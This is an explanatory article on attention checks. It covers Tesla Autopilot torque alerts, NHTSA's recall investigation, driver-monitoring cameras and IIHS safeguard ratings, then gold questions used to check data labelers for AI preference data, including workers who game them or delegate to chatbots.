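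It is unclear whether all the locked-out drivers were inattentive. Usable video of the drivers' hands exists for nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those nine the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first alert began. These drivers may have been absorbed in another activity with one hand on the wheel, which would justify the lockout. Some may have thought they were already doing what the car required. The researchers could code eye movements in only five of the 16 cases, so it is not possible to tell from the video which explanation applies.

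Lockouts deter a driver from ignoring an alert for half a minute, but not from answering 300 alerts promptly and doing something else in between. Mueller and colleagues propose that manufacturers start the alerts earlier, escalate them faster, and account for how many alerts a driver has recently had and how far those alerts escalated. Counting alerts would address the behavior the researchers saw most often, because the driver could no longer answer each reminder as if it were the first. They present this as an idea for testing. With a torque sensor, counting alerts would also penalize the many drivers whose hands were on the wheel all along.

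Other limits of the study affect all its results. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men. All of them were new to the car as well as to Autopilot, so some of what they learned may have been about the touchscreen or the steering. One month is too short to show whether their behavior had settled. Darkness and sunglasses prevented the researchers from coding gaze in almost a third of the first-stage alerts. The study also could not measure any effect on crashes. IIHS noted that the safety effect of more frequent but shorter lapses is hard to judge. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, but at some point short lapses come so often that the moments of attention between them have little value.

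### Distraction in a second car

A companion study by IIHS and MIT avoids the problem of observing drivers only around alerts. As IIHS describes it, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its partial automation system, Pilot Assist, also required hands on the wheel. The researchers compared how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices on highways with Pilot Assist on and off.

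Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first group drove before either update, the second after an improvement to the lane-centering, and the third after a further change to the attention reminders. All three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist on than off, however much they used it. In the first two groups, distraction with the system on was more likely in the second half of the month than in the first, much as it was around alerts in the Tesla study. The third group showed no such increase, but it was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout the month.

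The new reminders cannot be credited with stopping the increase or blamed for the high level, because the third group differed in more than its software. After the second group, the researchers had begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said he could not attribute the differences to the updates. The comparison between driving with and without Pilot Assist also has a weakness, because drivers chose when to turn it on and may have done so when the road was easy or when they wanted to eat. Even so, drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, despite a rule that they keep their hands on the wheel and reminders to enforce it.

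### Crashes by drivers who had passed the check

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using the system. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22002). It reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 377 because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot was unrelated to the crash.

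The largest of the remaining groups was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, a person or an obstacle in its path. Thirteen of them were fatal. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was ten seconds or more. Data on the drivers' reactions existed for 135 crashes. In 82 percent of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all. One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a truck turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

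According to NHTSA, these drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. In the Beresfield collision, one crew passed its check and still missed a signal. NHTSA found the same failure in many crashes, across every version of Tesla's hardware.

The figures do not show how often inattentive drivers pass the check. Attentive drivers avoid many collisions, so a sample of crashes will always contain a large share of inattentive drivers, however good the check is. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's remote reporting mostly captured crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only about 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. The agency relied on the circumstances of the crashes and a comparison with other manufacturers. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on drivers with a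 system that operates in a wide range of conditions.

Tesla did not accept the analysis, but it agreed to a recall (number 23V838) to resolve the investigation and filed it on 12 December 2023. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla conceded in the filing that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update.

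NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes Tesla made to Autopilot. Tesla enlarged the text of the reminders and, on the Model 3 and Model Y, moved them higher on the central screen, closer to the driver's view of the road. It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and it made the attention requirements stricter near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway. It added an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this option on, accidentally overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. Finally, it introduced a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.

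The suspension goes further than the lockouts in the IIHS and MIT study, which lasted only until the end of the trip. Drivers can now get a strike toward suspension for frequent warnings as well as for an escalated one. This is close to what Mueller and colleagues later recommended, and it removes some of the advantage of answering each reminder quickly and letting go of the wheel again. All the cars in their study ran software from before the recall, so the results can't show whether the suspension works.

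The recall did not replace the torque sensor. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives as reasons new crashes, the results of the agency's own first tests, and the fact that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, the single-pull option, and could easily reverse it. Test staff found that a driver could change the setting even while driving.

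By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of control on slippery roads, and five involved an accidental override of the steering. The update did not prevent all such crashes, but we cannot tell whether it made them rarer without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven.

NHTSA's vehicle research center tested the warnings by covering the cabin camera and comparing cars with and without the update. According to NHTSA, the staff could not identify any difference in when the sequence of warnings began. With the camera covered, a car has to rely on signals such as steering torque, so the recall apparently did not change how long a driver in that condition had before the first reminder. The test was preliminary and measured only when the warnings began. Covering the camera may still have affected how soon a driver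 received a suspension, and the result does not apply when the camera has a view of the driver's face.

In a letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings with and without the update, the number of strikes and suspensions for every car, and the miles driven with Autopilot on. With these figures, one could calculate for two million cars what Mueller and colleagues calculated for 14 drivers. A fall in warnings per mile would not necessarily mean that drivers were paying more attention, because drivers who had learned to nudge the wheel early would also get fewer warnings.

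By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, about 99 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query appears to be unresolved. *NHTSA Investigations* lists it as open more than a year and a half after it began. That online list is undated, but its other entries suggest that it dates from 2026. NHTSA may have closed the query since, but news coverage in September 2026 mentioned no outcome.

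That coverage concerned a letter from Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi to the US transportation secretary. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. The videos can't show how common this is, and some may be staged. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. The agency had tried a version of the blocked camera more than two years earlier, in the test that found no change in when the warnings began.

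## Cameras that watch the driver's eyes

A driver-facing camera can record where the driver is looking, which is a closer proxy for attention than a hand on the wheel. Looking at the road is part of the driver's job, while nudging the wheel is not. But a driver can look at a hazard without noticing it or acting on it. A gaze check therefore falls somewhere between a response check and a performance check.

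### From a picture of the face to a warning

Most driver-monitoring cameras sit on the steering column, near the instrument panel or by the mirror, next to small lamps that emit near-infrared light. People can't see this light, so the camera can work at night without dazzling the driver. Software finds the face in each image and marks points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It then rotates a 3D model of a head until its points line up with those in the image. This gives the head pose, which is how far the driver has turned the head to the side, tipped it up or down, and tilted it toward a shoulder.

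Head pose is only a rough guide to gaze, because people can look down at a phone without lowering their chins, so the software also has to measure the eyes. One common method compares the center of the pupil with the reflection of the infrared lamp on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye rotates, the pupil moves much more than the reflection, so the distance between them indicates where the eye is pointing. Other systems use a neural network trained on pictures of people looking at known points.

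The software then extends a line from the eyes and works out whether it crosses the windshield, a mirror, the touchscreen or the driver's lap. If the estimated direction is off by three degrees, the error is less than 4 centimeters on a touchscreen 70 centimeters away, but about 2.6 meters on the road 50 meters ahead. A camera with that error can distinguish a glance at the windshield from one at the touchscreen, but can't show whether the driver is looking at a pedestrian or at the parked car beside her.

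The last component is a timer, which starts when the driver's gaze leaves the permitted area and triggers a warning at a set limit. If the limit is 3.5 seconds and the timer resets at every glance up, a driver can read for three seconds, look up for one, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, spending three-quarters of the time looking away. German train drivers settled into a similar rhythm on the safety pedal. A car can counter this pattern by adding up the driver's recent glances away.

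### What the camera cannot see

A gaze check avoids both of the torque sensor's errors. It passes a driver who holds the wheel lightly but watches the road, and it fails a driver who is looking at a phone, even if there is a weight on the wheel.

The camera needs a view of the driver's eyes. It works poorly at night without infrared lamps, which largely solve the problem of darkness. Some sunglasses block near-infrared light, so the software can use only the driver's head pose. A low cap can also hide the eyes.

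A covered lens is easy to detect, but deciding how the car should respond is harder. The car can refuse to turn on the automation, but it may then also refuse an attentive driver whose sunglasses block the camera's view. It can instead fall back on checking the steering wheel, but then an inattentive driver can switch to this weaker check by taping over the camera. Tesla took the second approach in 2024, when it made the cabin camera the main check for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its system that also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. The wheel reminders return when the camera has no clear view of the driver's eyes.

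### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS tests how well cars deal with such tricks. According to IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a test driver does the following:

- covers the camera with foil, before and after turning on the automation
- drapes cheesecloth over a baseball cap, which hides the face but leaves the driver a view of the road
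- looks at the center of the steering wheel, first with the eyes alone and then with the head lowered too
- holds a foam block the size of a phone in both hands, and in cars that monitor the wheel does so again with an ankle weight strapped to the rim.

The car has 10 seconds to warn a driver who covers the lens or face during the drive, and 15 seconds to react to lowered eyes or busy hands. IIHS runs each test three times and counts the worst result. A car gets credit for tracking the eyes or head only if it also passes both lens tests and at least one of the two face tests.

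Driver monitoring is one of seven categories. The others include when the car gives reminders, what it does if the driver ignores them, and whether the automation works with seat belts unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off. Each category adds demerits, and a total of 50 or more makes the overall rating poor.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports ratings for 14 systems from nine brands. One was acceptable overall, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table shows six of the 14 systems, with totals calculated from the published weights.

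| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Safety features | Total demerits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Acceptable | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Good | 50 | Poor |
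| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 110 | Poor |

The overall rating does not reliably show how well a car checks attention. No system earned a good rating for driver monitoring, and only Ford's two systems earned an acceptable one. They warned the driver immediately when something covered the lens or the face, though they failed to detect the foam block. Both were rated poor overall because of their safety features, a category in which a poor rating alone adds 50 demerits. Lexus Teammate, which had the best overall rating, did no better on monitoring than a Mercedes-Benz that had no driver-facing camera but could detect hands off the wheel.

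Super Cruise, the hands-free system from General Motors (GM), met every requirement for reminders in a test where the driver looked down with both hands full, so it evidently detected something. Its poor rating for monitoring probably comes from the rule that a car gets no credit for tracking the driver's eyes or head if it fails the tests in which the camera lens or the driver's face is covered.

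To earn a good rating for reminders, a car must warn the driver in two ways, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds. Teammate did so after four seconds and began to slow down after 16. Seven systems did not give both warnings in the first 15 seconds. Even a warning at ten seconds can be too late. In 90 of the 109 Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA estimated how early the hazard was visible, a driver who looked down just as the hazard came into view would have hit it before that warning began.

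IIHS runs the tests in dry weather and daylight, and its drivers do not wear sunglasses in tests that involve eye tracking, so the ratings are not evidence of how the cameras perform at night or with sunglasses on. The testers also do not have months of practice at timing their glances.

The 2024 ratings seem to be the newest. The IIHS ratings page lists only the same 14 systems, all in cars from model years 2021 to 2024, and the institute's news releases from May to October 2026 announced no others. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the Autopilot recall.

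### A phone at eye level

Drivers were using BlueCruise, one of the two systems with the best monitoring in the IIHS tests, in two fatal crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. KTVZ (2026) reports that in each crash a Ford Mustang hit stopped vehicles, and neither the driver nor the automation braked or tried to steer around them. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a cellphone, according to Collision Repair Mag. The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed the limitations of driver monitoring as one of the safety issues in both crashes.

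Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports the agency's finding that such systems can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is holding a phone up in front of their face. The camera measures where the driver's eyes are pointed, and in both cases they are pointed toward the windshield. The IIHS tests would not reveal this problem, because the driver never looks at a phone at eye level. In the eye and head tests, the driver looks down at the steering wheel, and in the hand-monitoring tests, the driver watches the road while holding the foam block in front of the wheel. A camera that also recognized phones, or a hand holding one, might detect this kind of distraction.

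Ford responded that no quality defects or equipment failures had been found in BlueCruise. That can be true and the NTSB's criticism still hold, because a camera working as Ford designed it can classify a driver as attentive when they are looking at a phone held high enough. Two crashes are too few to show how often drivers do this, though a driver who gets a warning for every look down has a reason to learn to hold the phone higher.

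### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Even perfect gaze tracking could not show whether a driver is thinking about the road. In *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024), Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who studies automated vehicles, said her research shows that the driver's brain has little to do once a car takes over the steering. Many drivers then rely on the system too much and stop paying attention. A driver's head can be still and her eyes on the road, Cummings said, and "you can be a million miles away in your head." She thinks no monitoring technology can force people to pay attention.

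*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour before the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking at it.

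The result supports Cummings's conclusion but suggests a somewhat different cause. The researchers attributed the crashes to mistaken expectations, meaning that the drivers saw the object but did not realize in time that they had to act. Such a driver may be fully attentive but waiting for the car to brake. People may also trust a car more on a test track, where they assume that nobody will let them get hurt, so the 28 percent who crashed are not a reliable estimate for highways. But the experiments show that a driver can pass a gaze check and a hands check at the same time and still fail to prevent a crash.

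Recarte and Nunes (2000), in *Effects of verbal and spatial-imagery tasks on eye fixations while driving*, asked people to do mental tasks while driving an ordinary car. The drivers' gaze became more concentrated, and they looked less at the mirrors and the speedometer. A preoccupied driver may therefore stare straight ahead and pass a simple gaze check. A check that also required regular glances at the mirrors would be harder to pass while preoccupied, at least until those glances became a habit too.

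### What regulators require and what Tesla allows

The United States has no federal guidelines for how carmakers should implement partial automation, as the NTSB pointed out in its recommendations to NHTSA. The NTSB called for performance standards and better monitoring for distraction, but it cannot impose them.

European rules are more specific. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires a distraction warning on new models from July 2024 and on all new cars from July 2026, whether or not they have partial automation. The car must warn a driver who looks down into the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at lower speeds. UN Regulation 171, which covers partial automation, took effect in September 2024 and requires cars to prompt drivers to look at the road after at most five seconds of looking away. All three limits are well under the ten seconds that IIHS allows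 for a good rating. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, awards points for driver monitoring, but carmakers don't need them to sell cars. In September 2025, China's industry ministry proposed mandatory requirements for partial automation, including driver monitoring.

In December 2025 a user asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using FSD version 14.2.1. According to Fortune (2025), he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," and safety experts said this was illegal. Electrek reported that Musk had told shareholders a month earlier that Tesla would allow texting after looking at its safety statistics. If the camera check allows longer glances at a phone in light traffic, drivers will get fewer needless warnings, but passing it will be weaker evidence that they are watching the road.

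Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, notes that the fine print of a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old still requires the driver to watch the road. The driver's attention may be critical in poor visibility. In March 2026, Claims Journal reports, NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with FSD over concerns that the system may fail to detect problems or warn the driver in those conditions.

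Tesla may also be preparing to use the camera to check the driver's identity. *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD* (Jadhav, 2026) describes code for a feature that could stop FSD from starting if the face in the driver's seat doesn't match an approved profile. This could keep an unapproved teenager from using FSD, but an approved driver could still fall asleep.

Meanwhile, drivers are getting less practice at stepping in. Tesla says that FSD V15, which reached early-access users in November 2026, needs 25 times fewer critical interventions, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company doesn't say what it is comparing V15 with. If Tesla is right, the car is safer, but its drivers have even less reason to expect a failure, and expecting no failure seems to have misled the drivers on the test track.

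### Letting the driver steer

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. With cooperative steering, the automation stays on while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. To test this, IIHS staff steer gently to within 30 centimeters of the lane line, hold the car there for at least five seconds and let go. The car earns a good rating if its lane-centering never switches off. GM's Super Cruise and both Tesla systems earned poor ratings because theirs switched off.

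Cooperative steering is meant to keep drivers involved by letting them steer now and then, which reduces the need for reminders. Steering around a pothole is also much better evidence of attention than nudging the wheel when prompted, because the driver must have seen the pothole. But cooperative steering doesn't require drivers to touch the wheel, so they can still let the car do everything.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. When the driver steers within the lane, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while GM's and Tesla's stop centering the car. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel. In one video the road was clear, in another the car passed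 a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in a third the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

The two groups gave similar answers about their hands on the clear road. But owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely to say they would pass the steady pickup without touching the wheel, and 48 percent less likely for the weaving one. They were also 36 percent more likely to say they would steer to one side on the clear road, 26 percent more likely beside the steady pickup and 29 percent more likely beside the weaving one.

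These are relative differences, so a fall from 50 to 30 percent or from 5 to 3 percent would count as 40 percent less likely. They are also based on what people say they would do after watching a video, knowing that something is about to happen. A driver who has stopped watching the road would not see the trailer.

A larger problem is that the owners had chosen their cars. Ford and Nissan used one design and GM and Tesla used the other, so any other difference between the two groups of owners could explain the result. People who like to steer may prefer cars that let them, and Tesla owners may trust their cars more around a weaving trailer. Rules about keeping hands on the wheel are a less likely explanation, because each group included one system that required it and one that allowed hands-free driving. The groups also gave similar answers for the clear road, which suggests that they did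 not simply differ in how much they liked to take their hands off the wheel.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, thinks drivers may become reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time, but she says there could be many reasons for the difference. Most owners in both groups believed that their systems stayed on while they steered, so few GM and Tesla owners can have deliberately avoided steering for fear of switching the system off. Months of having to reactivate it might still have shaped their habits. To find out whether the design is responsible, researchers could lend the same car model to two randomly chosen groups of drivers, turn on cooperative steering for only one group, and film what the drivers do when a truck drifts toward them.

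## Test questions hidden in data labeling work

Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems can check whether those workers are paying attention by mixing gold questions, whose answers the company already knows, in with the real items. The workers might draw boxes around the faces in a photograph or choose the better of two chatbot answers, often at home and for a small sum per item. A carmaker can't test drivers in quite this way, because it can't put a dummy barrier on a highway to see whether they brake.

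The company first gets reliable answers to the gold questions, often from experts, then adds the questions to each worker's queue in the same format as everything else. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues used one gold question for every four ordinary ones in some experiments, and varied the pattern so that workers could not predict when the next would appear. They also cite a rule of thumb from earlier research on estimation tasks that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would get 20.

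The gold score is the share of gold questions that a worker answers correctly. A worker who gets 43 out of 50 right scores 86 percent, and the company treats that as an estimate of the worker's accuracy on the real items. The company can then pay a bonus, send a warning, block the worker or throw out the labels.

A short test is easy to pass by luck. Someone who guesses between two options has a 25 percent chance of getting two out of two gold questions right, about a 5 percent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10, and less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least 16 out of 20.

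Many companies and researchers also use attention questions, which tell the worker to give a particular answer, such as the third option. These are response checks. They can expose someone who clicks without reading, but a worker who can't do the job, or isn't trying to, can still pass them. A gold question is a performance check, because the worker has to judge the item correctly. Gold questions work only if workers treat them like any others.

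### Recognizing the gold questions

Suppose a worker recognizes 80 percent of the gold questions. He answers those carefully, with 95 percent accuracy, and guesses on everything else, where he is right half the time. His gold score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 percent, but his accuracy on the questions the company needs labeled is only 50 percent.

If he recognizes fewer gold questions, his score falls by 4.5 percentage points for every 10 points of recognition.

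| Gold questions recognized | Gold score | Accuracy on real items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% | 50% |
| 40% | 68% | 50% |
| 20% | 59% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

If the pass mark is 80 percent, a labeler who takes care only on the gold questions he recognizes has to recognize about two-thirds of them to expect a pass. If one item in ten is gold and he recognizes 80 percent of them, he can take care on only 8 items in every 100.

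An honest worker who is right 86 percent of the time on everything gets the same gold score as the guesser. Adding gold questions of the same kind doesn't help the company tell the two apart, because it only measures the 86 percent more precisely. Comparing workers with each other may help. If two honest workers are each right 86 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 76 percent of two-option items. The guesser will agree with either of them on only half of the real items. Comparing workers is less useful when the labels are matters of taste, since honest people then disagree too.

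A company with few gold questions will soon repeat them, and workers may remember the ones they have seen. Researchers have also shown that workers who collude can identify gold questions.

Workers may have reasons other than laziness to save their effort for the test questions. In a survey of American data workers by the CWA, a communications workers' union, the median wage was $15 an hour. Among workers given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers in that position have to rush something, and they have the most to lose by rushing the test questions.

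### Paying a bonus for passing

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out mathematically what happens when a company pays a bonus for passing such a test. They describe each worker, or annotator, by a commitment parameter θ (theta) between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, θ is the probability that the annotator judges an item with full care, and otherwise the annotator picks at random. If careful people choose answer A 95 percent of the time, this annotator chooses it with probability 0.95θ + 0.5(1 − θ), which is 95 percent when θ = 1, 72.5 percent when θ = 0.5 and 50 percent when θ = 0.

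The company can't observe θ, so it estimates θ as the value that makes an annotator's answers to n gold questions most probable. Every annotator gets a base wage, and those whose estimate reaches a pass mark also get a bonus. The annotators know this and choose their own θ by weighing a better chance of the bonus against the effort.

If annotators did not adjust their effort, far fewer of them would fail a longer test through bad luck. For annotators whose usual accuracy is comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of failing falls exponentially with the length of the test. If one in ten of them fails a test of 25 questions, roughly one in 10,000 would fail a test of 100.

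When a test is more precise, annotators can work only slightly above the pass mark with less risk of failing, so a sensible annotator cuts back to that level. A company that wants a certain level of effort therefore has to set the pass mark just below it. Some annotators who do exactly what the company wants will then fail by chance.

Liu and colleagues show how thin the margin gets. Write τ (tau) for the pass mark and W for the bonus, and assume that each gold question gives a score with normally distributed noise. The expected gain from a little more commitment is then

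W × √(n/2π) × exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2).

The annotator stops adding effort when this gain equals the burden of the extra effort, which does not depend on n. When n is large, the resulting margin θ − τ is close to √(log n / n). The noise in the estimate is about 1/√n, so the margin is only about √(log n) times the noise. The chance of still falling below the pass mark is then proportional to 1/√(n log n).

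This rate describes how fast the randomness of the bonus shrinks as the company adds gold questions, when annotators respond to the test and work at the level the company wants. The randomness is measured by the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which is nearly the same as the chance of failing when failures are rare. In the example above, going from 25 to 100 gold questions would cut failures from 10 percent to about 4 percent, instead of to 0.01 percent. Liu and colleagues also prove that no choice of pass mark and bonus can guarantee a faster rate. The same expression limits how much the company loses because it can't see and dictate commitment directly.

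The company could instead pay in proportion to the gold score. Its loss compared with the ideal then shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but Liu and colleagues point out that the company has less control over the level of commitment annotators choose.

All of this assumes that annotators have the same θ on gold questions as on real items. The worker who recognizes 80 percent of the gold questions violates that assumption. From his score of 86 percent, the company would estimate his commitment at 0.8, the share of gold questions he recognizes, although his commitment on the real items is zero. This is why Liu and colleagues want gold questions to have the same format as the other items and to come from the same kind of material.

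Gold questions also need nearly certain answers. Liu and colleagues give two short histories of the bed as an example of an unclear case. If careful people split evenly over which is better, a careful annotator and one who flips a coin will give the same answers on average, so the question can't be used to estimate θ. If careful people favor one answer by 60 to 40, full commitment raises the chance of the expected answer by only 10 percentage points over guessing, compared with 49 points when 99 percent of them agree. Careful annotators can also lose the bonus on an uncertain gold question because their opinion is unusual.

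Liu and colleagues find suitable items with a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They select the items on which the model is most confident and suggest that experts then check them. Among the tenth of items on which the model was most confident, its prediction matched the recorded label more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

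Test questions need clear right answers but must also look like the rest of the work, and these requirements conflict to some extent. Many real choices between chatbot answers are close, so a very easy one may stand out. A worker who skims may also get the easy ones right and the close ones wrong. Their score on the test questions is then higher than their accuracy on the real work, even if they didn't recognize any of the tests.

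Labels also seem least stable on close calls. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which fifty people recruited online through Prolific chose between pairs of AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants noticed only 9 percent of 200 swaps. They may still have chosen carefully, since someone can read two similar answers with care and then forget which one they picked. But a good gold score on clear cases would be little evidence that the same person has a settled preference on close ones.

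In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets of human feedback. For 18.6 percent of prompts, this flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Some of these flips may have come from removing annotators with minority views rather than careless ones, so the figure is not a measure of inattention.

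### Gold questions against attention questions

Liu and colleagues compared gold questions with attention questions in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator chose the safer response in nine pairs of chatbot responses. Seven of the pairs were ordinary items with fairly clear answers, and two were tests. The tests were gold questions for 45 annotators. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a note in the prompt telling them which response to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on the tests, and that the tests looked similar to the other items.

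Attention questions have little to do with the task, as one of the pairs shows. A user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. Response 1 advises against it, and Response 2 explains how to do it. The attention question was a note to select Response 2, although the annotators' job was to choose the safer response. An annotator who read only the note would pass, while one who judged both responses well but overlooked the note would fail.

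The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary items.

| Test | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The larger gap suggests that gold questions are better at separating good annotators from poor ones, as one would expect, but chance could easily explain the difference. The gaps differ by only about 4 points, with 45 people in each group and seven items per person. The test also used only two gold questions, so a pure guesser would have passed one time in four. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens up to a hundred.

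Annotators who failed still got more than 80 percent of the ordinary items right, far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so discarding all their work would lose many good labels. Liu and colleagues also suggest that gold questions influence annotators' behavior more strongly, but the gaps can't establish that. A gap measures how well a test sorts people, and it could be large even if the test made nobody work harder.

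### Telling workers how they did

Workers normally don't learn which questions were gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues instead showed workers their results immediately after each gold question, a method called visible gold. The workers, recruited through Amazon's labor marketplace Mechanical Turk, drew boxes around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces.

The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect match scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. Without visible gold, the average score was 73.7, and it fell as the number of faces rose. Most workers would find it tedious to draw more boxes for the same pay.

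Changing the pay or the workflow did not help. Paying in advance according to the number of faces lowered the average to 69.1, and paying a bonus afterward for each correct face lowered it to 59.5. Two ways of splitting crowded photographs into smaller jobs gave averages of 67.5 and 71.7, and passing a photograph from one worker to the next gave 55.6.

Visible gold raised the average to 75.5. After submitting a gold photograph, workers saw how many faces they had missed, how accurate each box was, and where the correct boxes were. An improved version reached 79.3. It used many gold photographs at the start and fewer later, showed a running score, and added bonuses for good work. A worker who failed a gold photograph got another one straight away, and could be blocked after repeated failures.

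The timing of feedback seems to matter in long jobs. The quality of work declined over time when workers had no visible gold or had it only at the beginning, but it stayed steady when gold photographs kept appearing. Mackworth's participants also watched his clock better when they had feedback. Whether the consequence was a warning or a bonus made no significant difference.

Part of the improvement may have come from workers leaving rather than getting better. Many people who met visible gold stopped after a few photographs. The researchers count this as an advantage, and it is one for the company, but it means the rise from 73.7 to 79.3 doesn't measure how much a given worker improved. The final version also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

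The workers had all qualified for this type of task beforehand, and faces have clear outlines. It would be harder to give feedback on which of two essays is better, and if the official answer is debatable, the feedback would train workers to imitate whoever wrote that answer. Each visible gold question also works only once per worker, because the worker then sees the correct answer.

### Handing the work to a language model

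A worker who gives every item to a chatbot doesn't need to recognize the gold questions, because the chatbot answers them along with the real items. If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time on both, the gold score is still a fair estimate of the labels' accuracy.

For some tasks, such as reading the date on an invoice, it may not matter that a chatbot did the work, as long as the answer is correct. But people's choices between chatbot answers are supposed to show what people prefer, and a language model's choices are at best a prediction of that.

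Delegation also weakens the usual protection against mistakes, which is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If three workers are each right 90 percent of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time. If all three instead use the same answers from a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is also right 90 percent of the time. The company pays three workers for what is really one opinion, and their agreement may make the labels look more reliable than they are.

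Gold questions with near-certain answers are particularly weak at catching workers who delegate to a chatbot. When Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select gold questions, the model was more accurate on the selected items than on the rest. If chatbots are also more accurate on those items, a worker who delegates will score higher on the gold questions than on the real ones, even without recognizing any as tests.

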